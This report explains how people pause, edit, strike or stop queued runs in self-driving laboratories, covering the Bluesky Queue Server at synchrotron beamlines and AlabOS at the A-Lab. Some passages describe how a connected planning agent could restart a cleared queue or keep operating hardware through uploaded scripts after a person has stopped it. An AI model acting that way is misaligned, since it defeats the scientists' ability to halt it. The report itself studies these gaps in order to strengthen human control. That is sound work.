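# Pausing, Editing and Vetoing Queued Experiments During a Running Autonomous Laboratory Campaign

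## How people supervise a campaign that is already running

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, runs them on instruments and robots, analyses the results and uses them to choose the next experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a drug-discovery robot from 2015. Similar laboratories now work in chemistry, materials science, biology and engineering. A campaign is a series of experiments with one objective, and each experiment or measurement within it is a run.

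Campaigns can last for days or months, continuing through nights and weekends. Scientists usually set the campaign limits (the objective, methods, materials and budget) before the start. The software then proceeds without them, but they can still pause the work, change the list of waiting runs, remove some of those runs or end the campaign. How useful it is to step in depends on what stage a run has reached by then and how long it took someone to find out that something was wrong.

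### The path of one run

The two most important pieces of software are the planner, which chooses the next runs, and the scheduler, which holds the queue and assigns runs to machines. The planner may be a statistical algorithm or an AI agent. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Toronto in enough detail to follow a single run through a full cycle.

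The instrument there separates the compounds in a sample and then identifies them by mass. The planner, a language-model agent, reads the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget, then picks one well (a small vessel on a plate of reactions) to measure next. Before the job is queued, software on the laboratory's server confirms that the emergency stop is off, that the well is on the approved list and not already waiting, that budget remains and that the measurement method is the approved one. A second service verifies that the sample exists and opens a record with the status "submitted". A third, on the computer beside the instrument, locks the instrument so that no other session can use it and adds the job to a first-in, first-out queue that holds up to 20 runs.

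The run is still queued, and nothing physical has happened yet. When its turn comes, the instrument injects the sample, and from then on the run is in flight. When the run ends, the raw file goes to a database. A background process finds the file, updates the campaign's records and starts a new turn of the agent, which interprets the data and picks another well.

A person can act at most of these points. They approve the limits beforehand, and they can withdraw the agent's permission to execute, which takes effect before its next action that would change anything. They cannot stop a measurement in progress, because neither the Stop control nor the emergency stop interrupts an injection that the instrument has begun. They can discard a bad result afterwards, but the agent does not wait for them to do so. The emergency stop blocks new submissions and keeps the agent from waking, but the list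 of controls in Liu and colleagues does not specify what happens to jobs already in the queue. The service that holds those jobs does have an abort control.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every device return one of three states. "Accepted" means only that a command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means that its completion condition holds, and "failed" means that the device or the connection cannot finish it. Much of the framework is still only a design, but the distinction is already useful, because a screen that showed accepted runs as running would hide the last chance to remove them.

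### Gates and switches

A person can supervise a running campaign by approving each experiment before it runs, or by objecting to experiments that would otherwise run. People call the first being in the loop and the second being on the loop, though they use both terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if it produces the output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. An older scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. On that scale, the step between them is one more increment of automation, but Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind there. That seems right for a laboratory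 at night, because experiments that need approval stop while the scientist sleeps, and experiments that run by default continue.

The same person can approve a campaign and stop individual runs within it. In Toronto, the campaign cannot begin until somebody clicks Approve, but each run after that goes ahead unless that person stops it.

Baum and Laux also sort the corrective roles by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however many hours that takes. In a queue, a person can veto a run until it begins, but after that they can often change only what comes next. Baum and Laux call setting limits in advance anticipatory control, and they count it as corrective only if people can revisit the limits later. Limits that can be revised between campaigns would meet that condition, but they would not help someone who discovers during a campaign that the approved range was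 wrong.

Keeping the gate for every run slows the campaign and may not add much safety. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) apply the same taxonomy to tutors who review an AI learning assistant, and they argue that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. A scientist who clicks Approve forty times a day may slow the campaign without overseeing it. The switch has its own weakness, because Baum and Laux insist that a person in a position to correct the system must also be prepared and able to intervene.

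### What a person can command

Laboratories name their commands differently, and two buttons with the same label can do different things. The terms below have fixed meanings here.

| Command | Queued runs | In-flight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stay in place; none starts until someone resumes | Finish, or hold at a safe point if the method has one |
| Drain | None starts | Finish normally, until the machines are empty |
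| Reorder | Same runs, new sequence | No effect |
| Edit | The chosen run gets new settings before it starts | No effect |
| Strike | The chosen run leaves the queue and never happens | No effect |
| Amendment | The campaign limits change; waiting runs may need checking against them | Usually no effect |
| Stop | The campaign ends and none starts | Finish or abort, depending on the instrument |

Most of the uncertainty is in the right-hand column of the pause and stop rows. Bluesky, a control system for X-ray beamlines, can pause immediately or at the next checkpoint, but many instruments can do neither. Zhang and colleagues propose giving every action its own cancellation rule and marking operations with irreversible physical effects, so that the software can require a higher level of approval or refuse to retry them automatically. Mixing two reagents, for example, can't be undone, and it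 helps to know this before pausing or stopping a run.

Commands that change only queued runs are mostly harmless, but reordering can affect other runs. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026) notes that queued experiments need not finish in order, but that adding one affects every later experiment in the campaign because they share machines. The scheduler may also be moving runs. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes software that pauses tasks, reorders them or transfers them to other devices when delays occur. A person who moves a run to the front should probably check later that it is still there.

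Edits can do damage that is harder to notice. The Toronto campaign locks one measurement method for all its runs because peak areas and timings are comparable only within one method. Someone who shortened the method for a single queued run would get a valid measurement but couldn't compare it with the rest. An edit also gives the planner a result for a run it did not propose, so the record has to show the settings the machine actually used.

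### Knobs and gauges

A person can also leave the queue alone and change how the planner chooses experiments. Snapp and Brown (2023) wrote a guide to this, *Driving school for self-driving labs*, after a two-year campaign in which their Boston University laboratory performed more than 25,000 experiments on 3D-printed structures. They compare the work to driving a car, with knobs (the settings an operator can change) and gauges (plots that help the operator decide when to change them).

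The planner in their account uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for any untried condition $x$ the model gives a predicted result $\tilde y(x)$ and an uncertainty $\tilde\sigma(x)$. A second formula, the acquisition function, scores how useful it would be to try $x$. One common choice, in their notation, is

$$a(x) = \tilde y(x) + \lambda\,\tilde\sigma^2(x).$$

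When $\lambda$ is zero, the planner chooses only conditions that it predicts will do well, while a large $\lambda$ makes it choose those where the model is most uncertain.

Snapp and Brown list six knobs: the range of conditions considered, the measure of performance, the statistical model, the acquisition function, the method for finding that function's maximum, and the choice of past data to fit. The four gauges relate to these knobs.

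- The response scatter plot sets results against each condition in turn. If the best results sit at the edge of the range, the range is probably too narrow.
- The parity plot sets predicted results against measured ones. Poor agreement means that the planner should explore before it tries to exploit what it has learned. In their own campaign a model fitted to 13,250 results levelled off near the top and underpredicted the best structures. Refitting it to the 4,060 results nearest the maximum helped, and cutting down to 410 made it worse.
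- The proximity plot shows how far the latest run lies from earlier ones, and so how adventurous the planner is being.
- The performance gamut spreads the results over two measures, such as toughness and stiffness, as a check that the single number under optimisation captures what the researchers want.

Operators can make these adjustments at any time without slowing the experiments, so this is on-the-loop work in the sense above. An adjustment affects only the planner's later choices, so runs already in the queue will go ahead under the old settings unless someone removes them. Widening the range may need an amendment if the old range was part of what people approved.

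The gauges describe the optimiser but give little information about the hardware. A point far off the parity line might be the result of a clogged needle, or it might be a discovery. For this reason, Snapp and Brown warn against rejecting outliers automatically and advise using all the available data to judge whether the machine performed a given experiment correctly.

### Alarmed and silent failures

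An alarmed failure, such as a jammed rack or a lost connection, produces an error message, while a silent failure produces plausible output and no message. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* makes the same distinction between explicit failures, where the device reports an error, and implicit ones, where the device keeps running but violates assumptions about its accuracy or state.

Control software is mostly built around the first kind. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory at MIT that makes dye-like molecules, where each machine returns one of four responses to a command: success, already busy, an error it can recover from, or an error that needs a person. A machine that dispensed the wrong liquid without detecting the mistake would report success. The paper adds that the outcome of a reaction may stay unknown until the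 analysis, several steps later, so even a perfectly attentive observer might see nothing wrong until then.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs optimisation campaigns. Before leaving the agent to monitor a campaign, the operator showed it an example of a wrong result: a yield of zero, no peak position, an empty error field and a "pass" value of true. A program that read only the last two fields would have recorded this as a valid measurement. The operator told the agent that it could stop the campaign after five or six zero yields in a row where some yield was expected. This rule takes several runs to trigger, because a single zero may be a real chemical result, but the agent can apply it overnight without the operator.

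*AEGIS* (2026), on monitoring liquid-handling robots, identifies two sources of silent failure: protocol mistakes that pass every syntax check, and physical faults that are not flagged in the robot's log. In both cases, bad data enters the planner's model and skews its later suggestions.

### What a late veto costs

The veto delay is the time from the start of a fault until a person's intervention takes physical effect. Someone has to notice the fault, decide what to do and send the command, and then the machine has to respond. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar safety metric, the time from failure to a safe state, which also covers stops the software makes by itself.

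For an instrument that does one run after another, a rough estimate of the damage is

$$N \approx \frac{D}{t} + k,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs affected, $D$ the veto delay, $t$ the time per run and $k$ the number of in-flight runs that nobody can stop. To avoid counting a run twice, $D$ ends when the command keeps the next run from starting.

In a hypothetical campaign where each run takes 40 minutes, a needle clogs at 23:00 and raises no alarm. A scientist sees the odd results at 07:00 and halts the queue at once. The 480-minute delay spoils 480/40 = 12 runs, plus the one in flight, for a total of 13. If the scientist instead took 15 minutes to decide and one minute to send the command, the estimate would rise only to 13.4. If an alarm had woken the scientist at 23:00 and the response had taken the same 16 minutes, it would be 1.4. Nearly all the loss here comes from the delay in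 noticing the fault, so a faster stop button would hardly reduce it.

The estimated number of spoiled runs cannot exceed the number left in the budget, so it would be eight rather than thirteen if only eight runs remained. An interlock, which is a device or fixed rule that blocks an action without waiting for a person, can shorten the delay. The estimate does not count later runs that work properly but are wasted because the planner chose their conditions using bad data.

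Under the same invented figures, requiring approval for each run would leave the instrument idle from 23:00 to 07:00 and lose about twelve runs every night. If people can intervene instead, the laboratory loses thirteen runs, but only on nights when something breaks. Judged by instrument time alone, approving each run is better only if faults occur almost every night. Instrument time is the wrong measure when a bad run could injure someone or use up an irreplaceable sample.

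A fault can ruin more samples on a line of several stations than on a single instrument. Suppose the line holds ten samples at once, each spending 400 minutes inside, with one entering and one leaving every 40 minutes as before. The fault is at the last station, and nobody can hold a sample partway. By 07:00 twelve samples have gone through the faulty station, and the ten still in the line will follow, for a total of 22. A fault at the first station would ruin about 13, because the samples further along had passed it before 23:00. The proportional gap is even larger when people step in quickly. If someone had stepped in after ten minutes, the single instrument would have lost one or two runs, and the line would still have lost about ten. Saving those ten would take a safe place to hold them between stations, not better alarms. Whether such a place exists depends on the chemistry, since a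 dry powder can often sit until morning but a reaction at temperature usually cannot.

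## Bluesky: controlling the queue at a synchrotron beamline

A synchrotron is a large ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays, and beamlines are the experimental stations around it. Research groups get beamline time in short blocks, so they often measure through the night. Many beamlines run on Bluesky, an open-source Python framework from NSLS-II, the synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its developers have documented nearly every command a supervisor might want, as well as what happens when several people and programs edit the same queue.

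### The engine and the queue

In Bluesky, a plan is the script for one run. It consists of small instructions, such as "set" for a motor or "read" for a detector, and may include many readings. A component called the Run Engine carries out the instructions. Scientists have traditionally typed each plan at a Python prompt, which Bluesky's *Introduction* describes as still the most common way of working.

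The Queue Server adds a list of waiting plans. *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II* (Gavrilov, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) describes its two processes. A manager holds the queue and answers requests from clients, and a disposable worker contains the Run Engine and controls the hardware. Clients may be graphical screens, scripts or autonomous agents, and several can connect at once. A scientist removing a plan and an agent submitting one send the manager the same kind of request. The manager's status report includes a code that changes whenever the queue does, so an agent can detect that somebody has edited the queue.

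This separation protects experiments from crashes. Some older graphical programs ran in the same process as the control code and were unreliable, whereas the Queue Server can finish a full queue with no client connected. The queue also survives a restart of the manager. Closing the agent's program is therefore not enough to end a campaign. If the agent had submitted twelve plans before somebody shut it down, all twelve would still run.

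Gavrilov and colleagues report that other facilities use or are evaluating the Queue Server, including the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, BESSY in Berlin and the Australian Synchrotron. A 2025 talk, *Expanding the QueueServer use case to further experiment*, explored using it with Sardana, the control system at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg. Gavrilov and colleagues also report that the server proved useful for autonomous experiments at NSLS-II, citing *Self-driving multimodal studies at user facilities* (Maffettone and colleagues, 2023). Gavrilov and colleagues do not describe anyone pausing those experiments or removing a run from the queue, and they give no figures for how quickly people intervened. The evidence below therefore mostly concerns how the controls work rather than how well people use them.

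### Two ways to pause

An immediate pause normally takes effect in less than a second, according to Bluesky. A deferred pause lets the plan continue to its next checkpoint, a place in the script where it is safe to restart. A typical scan has a checkpoint before each step. When the Run Engine pauses, it stops every motor it has used and runs any pause routines the devices have. When it resumes, it goes back to the most recent checkpoint and repeats whatever it had done since.

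Bluesky's *Tutorials* include logs of both kinds of pause, using a plan that takes six readings ten seconds apart. In the first log, someone requests a deferred pause after reading 1 and resumes seven minutes later, and the plan continues with reading 2. In the second, an immediate pause comes just after reading 2 appears on the screen. The engine cancels that reading and repeats it on resuming, so reading 2 appears twice in the live table.

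Which kind of pause is better depends on how long a reading takes and the consequences of repeating it. Suppose each reading takes 20 minutes, with a checkpoint before each one, and a scientist asks for a pause 15 minutes into a reading. A deferred pause would take effect five minutes later and lose nothing. An immediate pause would waste the 15 minutes, because the reading would have to be repeated. If X-rays damage the sample, the repeat also adds to its dose. But if a motor is moving towards something it might hit, five minutes is too long to wait.

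Plan authors can't put a checkpoint in the middle of a data point, and Bluesky automatically adds checkpoints after actions that are unsafe to repeat, such as preparing a device for use. If a user requests a deferred pause after the last checkpoint, the plan runs to its end without pausing.

Some experiments cannot resume after a pause, for instance because the sample is melting or ageing. A plan for such an experiment can include the instruction `clear_checkpoint`, after which any request to pause aborts the plan, so the operator's usual pause button ends the measurement. Anyone supervising a campaign overnight would want to know which queued plans contain that instruction.

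The worker may also reject a pause request that arrives while the engine is moving from one plan to the next, in which case Bluesky's *Controlling Run Engine Manager* tells users to send it again. This should be rare, but a script that pauses the beamline in response to a fault ought to check for a rejection. A successful reply means only that the manager has accepted the request. After a deferred request, the status report shows `pause_pending` as true until the plan reaches its checkpoint, and the engine's state then changes to "paused".

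During a pause, people can check readings and move motors, but the engine accepts no new plan until someone resumes or ends the current one. The data will not normally show the pause or what people did during it. Bluesky can record the time and type of each interruption, but this feature is experimental and off by default.

### Stop, abort and halt

There are three ways to end a paused plan, all of which keep the data collected so far. They differ in whether the plan can run its cleanup steps, such as moving motors back to their starting positions, in how the result is recorded, and in what happens to the plan's place in the queue. The last column follows Bluesky's *Using the Queue Server* and assumes the default settings.

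| Command | Cleanup | Mark in the record | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | Not needed yet | None yet | Continues from the last checkpoint |
| Stop | Yes | Success | Leaves the queue permanently |
| Abort | Yes | Aborted, which counts as a failure | Returns to the front of the queue |
| Halt | No | Failure | Returns to the front of the queue, and someone must restart the worker before anything else runs |

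Halt is for when the cleanup itself would cause harm, for example if returning a motor to its home position would push it into an obstacle. The developers call it an emergency stop, but it is a software command unrelated to the emergency-stop categories for machinery.

None of these commands fully vetoes a plan. Suppose a scientist sees that a scan is measuring the wrong sample. Stop removes the plan for good but marks the partial data as a success, so a planner that filters results by that mark would accept them. Abort marks the data accurately but returns the plan to the front of the queue, so the next person to start the queue will measure the wrong sample again. The scientist has to abort the plan and then remove it from the queue. By default there is time to do this, because the queue stops whenever a plan ends in any of these three ways.

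If a plan has used `clear_checkpoint`, a pause request aborts it, and the aborted plan goes back to the front of the queue. Restarting the queue would then run the plan from the beginning on a sample that may already have melted.

Bluesky's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to a stopped plan. According to the guide to the web interface, it stays at the front of the queue, as an aborted plan does, but according to the main manual, it leaves the queue. An example in the Bluesky tutorials supports the manual, since stopping the first of two queued plans leaves only one. It seems wise to check the queue before restarting it, whichever command ended the last plan.

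Two optional modes change these outcomes. In loop mode, finished plans go to the back of the queue so that the sequence repeats. Bluesky treats a stopped plan as finished, so it will run again too. In `ignore_failures` mode, the server goes on to the next plan after one fails. Under the default setting, one trivial error at 23:00 leaves the beamline idle until morning. But with `ignore_failures` on, a broken detector could make every plan in the queue fail, even though each failure produces an error message.

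### Letting the current plan finish

A request to stop the queue lets the running plan finish and prevents the next one from starting. This kind of drain is simple on a single beamline because only one plan runs at a time, unlike in a laboratory with samples at several stations. The request may stay pending for hours while the plan finishes, and Bluesky lets the operator cancel it during that time if it was a mistake or they change their mind.

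Control System Studio's *Queue Server* documents an operator screen with two buttons marked "Stop". The one in the queue panel stops the queue after the current plan finishes, while the one in the plan panel ends the current plan. An operator who wants a six-hour scan to finish but presses the one in the plan panel could cut it short, and the record would still mark the scan as a success.

Users can also add a stop to the queue as an item. The manager halts the queue when it reaches the stop, and someone can later restart from the next item. The tutorials suggest using this to change a sample, but it would also work as a planned review. A scientist who trusts the first ten plans of the night but wants to see their results before the next ten could place a stop between them. This brings back the approval gate for one decision without requiring it for every run. However, other clients can move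 or delete the stop like any other item, or replace it with a plan.

Clearing the queue does not always stop a campaign. It removes the waiting plans but not the running one, and Bluesky then stops the queue only if nobody has added a plan by the time the running one ends. An agent that submits a plan after each result could easily add one in time. If the autostart setting is on, an empty queue restarts whenever a plan arrives, so clearing it does not stop the campaign while the agent is still connected and submitting plans.

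A request to stop the queue turns off autostart. The agent can still add plans, but they wait until a client starts the queue again. If the agent has access to the start command, it can restart the queue itself.

### Striking the wrong run

Clients can add, move, edit and remove waiting plans even while the queue is running, and the changes take effect immediately. The manager also accepts batches of additions, moves or removals, and carries out either the whole batch or none of it. The running plan is no longer part of the queue, so most of these commands cannot change it.

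A client can specify which plan to remove by its position in the queue or by its unique identifier. Positions count from the front starting at 0, or from the back using negative numbers, where −1 is the last item. The identifier is a long code that the server assigns when the plan enters the queue. If the client gives neither, the server removes the last item.

Suppose one plan is running and five are waiting in the order A, B, C, D, E. A scientist notices that C has the wrong exposure time and decides to remove it by its position, which is 2 counting from zero. While the scientist is typing, the running plan ends and A starts. The queue is now B, C, D, E, with D at position 2. The command removes D, which was fine, and C runs after B with the wrong exposure time. The server reports success because it removed the plan at the requested position.

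The developers advise counting from the back of a running queue because the server takes plans from the front. This works in the example, where C is still at −3 after A leaves. But new plans go to the back by default, and the agent in an autonomous campaign keeps adding them. If the agent submits a plan F before the command arrives, −3 points to D instead of C.

| Waiting plans when the command arrives | Position 2 | Position −3 |
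|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (no change) | C | C |
| B, C, D, E (A has started) | D | C |
| A, B, C, D, E, F (the agent has added F) | C | D |
| B, C, D, E, F (both) | D | D |

In the last row, counting from either end of the queue removes the wrong plan. According to the Bluesky manual, positions are reliable only when no other client is changing the queue, and negative positions only prevent errors caused by the queue advancing. The shorter advice in the tutorials omits this condition, which an autonomous campaign violates almost by definition.

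Using the unique identifier solves the problem of position, because C keeps its identifier wherever it moves in the queue. If C has already started, it is no longer in the queue and the command removes nothing. The scientist then knows that C is running and can decide whether to pause and abort it.

A plan's content can change while its identifier stays the same. In Bluesky, updating a waiting plan, which is the default way to edit it, keeps the identifier, while replacing the plan creates a new one. If a colleague corrected the exposure time of C by updating it, a scientist who then removed C by its identifier would remove the corrected plan. If the colleague had replaced C instead, the old identifier would no longer match any plan, which would give the scientist a reason to look again. Replacing seems safer when several people supervise a queue, though it makes a plan harder to follow through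 its edits.

People working from a screen may never see the identifier. The queue table in Control System Studio shows each plan's index, type, name, parameters, user and group. BCDA-APS's *QServer* describes a browser panel in which users drag rows to reorder them or select several to delete. Such software can send the identifier when someone clicks a row, so the danger is greater when a person reads the index aloud to a colleague or types it into a script.

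The scientist could also request a queue stop before removing any plans. The running plan would continue, but no other plan could start, so only other clients could still change the queue.

### Locks and permissions

A user can lock the manager's queue, its worker environment or both with a key of their choice, and those other clients then need the key for the locked commands. A queue lock prevents clients without the key from adding, moving or removing plans. An environment lock prevents them from starting the queue or running anything on the hardware. Monitoring still works while a lock is in place.

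In the manual's example, a scientist locks the environment before entering the hutch, the enclosure that holds the experiment, to change a sample. Remote users and agents can still edit the queue, but they cannot start anything. The lock affects only new requests, so if the queue is already running, Bluesky continues through the remaining plans. To keep the beamline still, the scientist has to stop the queue, wait for the current plan to end and keep the environment locked. The lock also prevents an agent without the key from restarting the queue.

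A lock can also prevent a veto. Gavrilov and colleagues define the environment commands as those that start or affect the execution of code in the worker, which seem to include pausing and aborting a plan. If a scientist locks everything and goes home with the queue running, a colleague on the night shift may be able to watch a fault but not stop it. Restarting the manager does not clear the lock. Facilities can set an emergency key in advance, which can be used to unlock the manager but not to operate it while it is locked. Without one, the colleague would need a separate tool, access to the underlying database and a restart to remove the lock.

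Bluesky controls access through user groups, each with lists of the plans, devices and functions that its members may use. The developers point out that locks are not meant for this purpose. One tutorial shows how to change these lists on a working server to forbid a scan type called `grid_scan`. Such a change could be part of what this report calls an amendment to the campaign limits. The server checks a plan when a client submits it, so it would be sensible to review the plans already waiting after a rule is tightened.

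Controlling who may pause the queue or remove plans from it requires the web server. Gavrilov and colleagues explain that when clients connect directly to the manager over the local network, the connection can be encrypted but has no authentication or access control. Any client that can reach the manager can then start the queue or cancel a stop, unless someone has locked the manager. When clients connect through the web server, the facility can limit each user to certain commands. For example, it could allow an agent to add plans but not to start the queue or cancel a stop.

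### Suspenders

A suspender is a background process that monitors a signal, suspends the plan when the signal crosses a limit and lets it resume when conditions return to normal. Unlike the commands so far, it does not depend on someone noticing a problem. It acts as a software interlock on data collection but is no substitute for safety hardware.

In one Bluesky example, a suspender pauses a scan when the beam current falls below 2 and lets it resume once the current rises above 3. The gap keeps the scan from repeatedly stopping and restarting when the current hovers around one value. When the current drops during the second reading, the engine returns to the last checkpoint, waits, and takes that reading again. Other suspenders respond to a signal that rises too high, leaves a given range, or switches on or off. They can also run extra steps before suspending and before resuming, such as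 closing and reopening a shutter.

For a fault of this kind, the veto delay can fall to seconds without waking anyone. But this works only if someone has anticipated the fault and has a signal that reveals it. A beam-current suspender, for example, will not detect that a robot has loaded the wrong sample. It also affects a plan with `clear_checkpoint` the same way a pause does, so a brief dip in the beam would abort the plan.

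A beamline's suspenders may be active in interactive sessions but not under the Queue Server. *QueueServer*, by BCDA-APS, the controls group at the Advanced Photon Source, documents the configuration of the 4-ID beamlines. Their startup script checks whether it is running under the Queue Server and, if so, leaves out interactive prompts, a plotting command and the shutter suspenders. The prompts are clearly omitted because nobody is at the keyboard to answer them, but the group gives no reason for omitting the suspenders.

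There may be a good reason for this. The beamlines may check the shutter another way, or staff may prefer a queue that keeps moving to one that waits indefinitely for a shutter to open. If nothing else checks it, though, a closed shutter would hold up a scan that a scientist started from the terminal but not the same scan run from the queue. The detector would then record darkness for each reading, and the plan could finish normally. The failure could go unnoticed, because people are least likely to be watching when scans run from the queue. Anyone moving a beamline from interactive work to autonomous campaigns should test each suspender again under the Queue Server.

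### Commands that go around the queue

Removing a run from the queue prevents the Queue Server from carrying it out, but it does not prevent other software from moving the same motors. In issue 292 on the project's GitHub page, "Intentionality in (not) bypassing the queueserver", the user padraic-shafer argues that a beamline should have a single gateway for commands during an experiment, and that the Queue Server is the natural choice. Nothing enforced this at the time. Someone could use the Run Engine directly from a terminal, command a device through the software layer underneath, or change a value in the facility's control system. Padraic-shafer calls this "a recipe for chaos" when several users and programs are at work.

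The issue proposes that even a simple motor movement should go through the queue as a plan. Designers of graphical screens might send scans to the queue but connect the motor buttons directly to the hardware, in which case a scientist could move a motor in the middle of an agent's scan. The issue also suggests an intermediate layer that would keep such buttons working but turn each press into a queued plan.

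Scientists sometimes have good reasons to bypass the queue. A scientist aligning a sample may want to move a motor by hand while the detector records continuously, which is impossible if the movement has to wait for the recording to end. Troubleshooting is also quicker from a terminal. The "manual" state proposed in the issue would allow for these cases by pausing the queue and giving control to one authorised person. The issue was still open, with 21 comments, in a 2024 Ecosyste.ms listing.

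The Queue Server itself can also run work that bypasses the queue. It can run a single plan immediately without queueing it, though only when nothing else is running. It can also run any Python script in the worker. Such a script could start a plan outside the queue's management, which Bluesky advises against but does not prevent. Background scripts and functions can run at the same time as a queued plan, so someone who empties the queue and sees no running plan might think the beamline is idle while a background task is still active. The status report counts background tasks, so that number is worth checking too.

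Facilities can also let people connect a console directly to the worker. In one Bluesky tutorial, someone starts a plan from such a console and then pauses it through the manager. The pause works, but the manager's status is still idle, with no running item, while the Run Engine's status is paused. A queue stop would not end the plan, because the plan did not come from the queue. Closing the console does not end it either.

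The safest arrangement for an autonomous campaign is probably to give the agent only the commands for submitting plans and reading results. An agent that can upload scripts could keep operating the hardware after a person has stopped the queue, either because of a bug or because it was instructed to finish the measurement.

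## The A-Lab and other multi-station laboratories: stopping samples already in process

A beamline controlled by Bluesky runs one plan at a time, so anyone who pauses it knows which measurement will stop. In a laboratory with several stations, one batch of powder may be in a furnace while another is on a scale and a third waits for an X-ray instrument. A single robot arm may serve them all. Stopping one batch can leave its containers where the next batch has to go.

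The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders, then uses X-ray diffraction to identify what has formed. Software called AlabOS coordinates the robots and instruments. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laboratory processed over 3,500 samples with the software in about a year and a half, and that researchers submitted 149 samples on the busiest day.

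### Samples, tasks and reservations

AlabOS keeps a database of samples, devices, tasks and experiments. Each sample has a position, a place that can hold one sample at a time, such as one of the eight slots in a box furnace. The A-Lab has 289 of these positions across 28 devices. AlabOS's *Defining tasks* describes a task as the smallest unit of operation, such as heating a batch. An experiment is a graph of tasks in which each task waits for the ones before it. A single powder's run consists of several tasks (weighing and mixing, heating, grinding, diffraction, storage), and the later ones are still in the queue while the powder is in the furnace. Someone who no longer wants the sample can let the heating finish and cancel the remaining tasks.

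Before a task can use a device, it has to reserve that device and any positions it needs. In Fei and colleagues' example, a heating task first reserves a furnace and eight positions inside it, then reserves the robot arm to load the samples. The task keeps the furnace while the heating program runs but releases the arm so other tasks can use it. When the program ends, the task reserves the arm again, unloads the samples and releases everything.

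A manager process grants reservations by priority and then by order of submission. It does not take a device back from a task that holds it, so marking a sample as urgent gets it the next free furnace but can't displace a batch already heating. AlabOS's *Source code for alab_management.task_view.task_enums* sets low priority at 10, normal at 20 and high at 30, and reserves values of 100 and above for urgent requests and error correction.

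Fei and colleagues recommend giving unloading a higher priority. The A-Lab's diffractometer holds one sample at a time and can't measure the next until the arm removes the current one. If a task stopped between measuring and unloading, every sample behind it would wait even though the instrument was working.

### When a task fails, stops or waits for a person

Operators can cancel an experiment or a single task from a web dashboard. Tasks can also fail, or ask for help and wait.

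| Event | Task | Reserved devices and positions | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task meets an error that its code can't handle | Fails, and AlabOS notifies the operators | AlabOS releases them | Stay put until someone removes or replaces them |
| Someone cancels the task before it starts | Never runs | It holds none | Stay where the previous task left them |
| Someone cancels the task while it is running | Receives an error, which triggers its own procedure for halting | AlabOS releases them once the task exits | Stay wherever the halt leaves them |
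| The task asks a person for help | Waits for an answer | It keeps them | Stay put |

Fei and colleagues describe the failures, cancellations and requests for help. The reservation entries in the last two rows are inferred from their general rule that a task keeps its reservation until it leaves the block of code that made it.

After a failure, a furnace can be unreserved but still have eight crucibles inside. The database should show that it is full, because it records each sample's position separately. Fei and colleagues do not explain whether the manager would refuse to assign such a furnace to another task, but they expect people to clear the samples and reset the device before resuming. While a task waits for help, no other task can use its furnace or arm, so one question left unanswered at 02:00 could hold up several unrelated experiments.

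AlabOS separately tracks whether a running task has been told to cancel and whether it has stopped. According to *Source code for alab_management.task_manager.task_manager*, a loop that waits one second between passes looks for tasks with cancellation requests and sends each one an abort signal. The cancellation then changes from "pending" to "worker notified". At that point the task's process has received the abort error, but the robot arm may still be moving. Only the task status "cancelled" means that the task has stopped.

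A cancelled task is meant to halt without abruptly interrupting the robots, and how it does so depends on the task. Fei and colleagues do not describe whether cancelling a heating task turns off the furnace at once or lets the program finish, or whether the samples are taken out. The choice affects the chemistry, because a powder that has had half its heating is no longer the starting mixture and may not be the intended product. Putting it back in the furnace would not reproduce the planned temperature curve.

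The dashboard has buttons to cancel experiments and tasks, but Fei and colleagues do not mention one for a single sample. In their example, sixteen samples go through one weighing task and then split into heating batches of four, four and eight. If one sample in the batch of eight had the wrong recipe, cancelling the heating task would stop the other seven too. Grinding and diffraction take one sample at a time, so it would probably be better to let the bad sample finish heating and cancel its later tasks. The laboratory would lose one furnace slot for a few hours, but the bad result would not reach the planner.

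None of AlabOS's nine task statuses is called "paused", but operators can pause a device for maintenance, and AlabOS then stops assigning it to tasks. This drains the device, provided that the task already using it can continue, which Fei and colleagues do not specify. The status "requesting resources" could mislead someone looking for runs to remove, because it sounds as if nothing has happened yet. A heating task may well show this status twice more after reserving the furnace, including when the samples have finished heating and need the arm to take them out.

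Changing a procedure in mid-campaign is harder than changing a sample's settings, because a new task definition takes effect only after AlabOS restarts. On restarting, the software finds the tasks that were running or requesting resources when it stopped. For each in turn, it prompts a user to remove the samples, then marks the task as cancelled. No new task begins until a person has confirmed every removal on the dashboard. AlabOS's *alab_management.task_manager.task_manager module*, part of the current documentation, describes the same block. The precaution is sensible because the database may no longer match what is on the benches after a crash. However, an overnight crash can leave the whole laboratory idle until somebody clears the samples. Anyone who wants to correct a procedure should therefore let the current tasks finish before restarting.

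### Overnight alerts

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, June 2026), a journalist's account, describes the A-Lab after midnight, with nobody in the room. Work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or a precursor powder runs out, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to repair the fault.

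Sisson describes the line as halting, but AlabOS runs each task in a separate process, so a furnace that was already heating would presumably continue while the arm was stopped. Its samples would then stay inside until somebody freed the arm. A student working remotely may be able to get an arm moving again, but can't clean up spilled powder or refill an empty hopper.

The error counts in Fei and colleagues give some idea of how often this happens. In the table below, an unrecoverable error is one that made the whole task fail. The numbers of failures are calculated from the paper's percentages.

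| Task | Samples per task | Tasks | With any error | Unrecoverable | Failed tasks |
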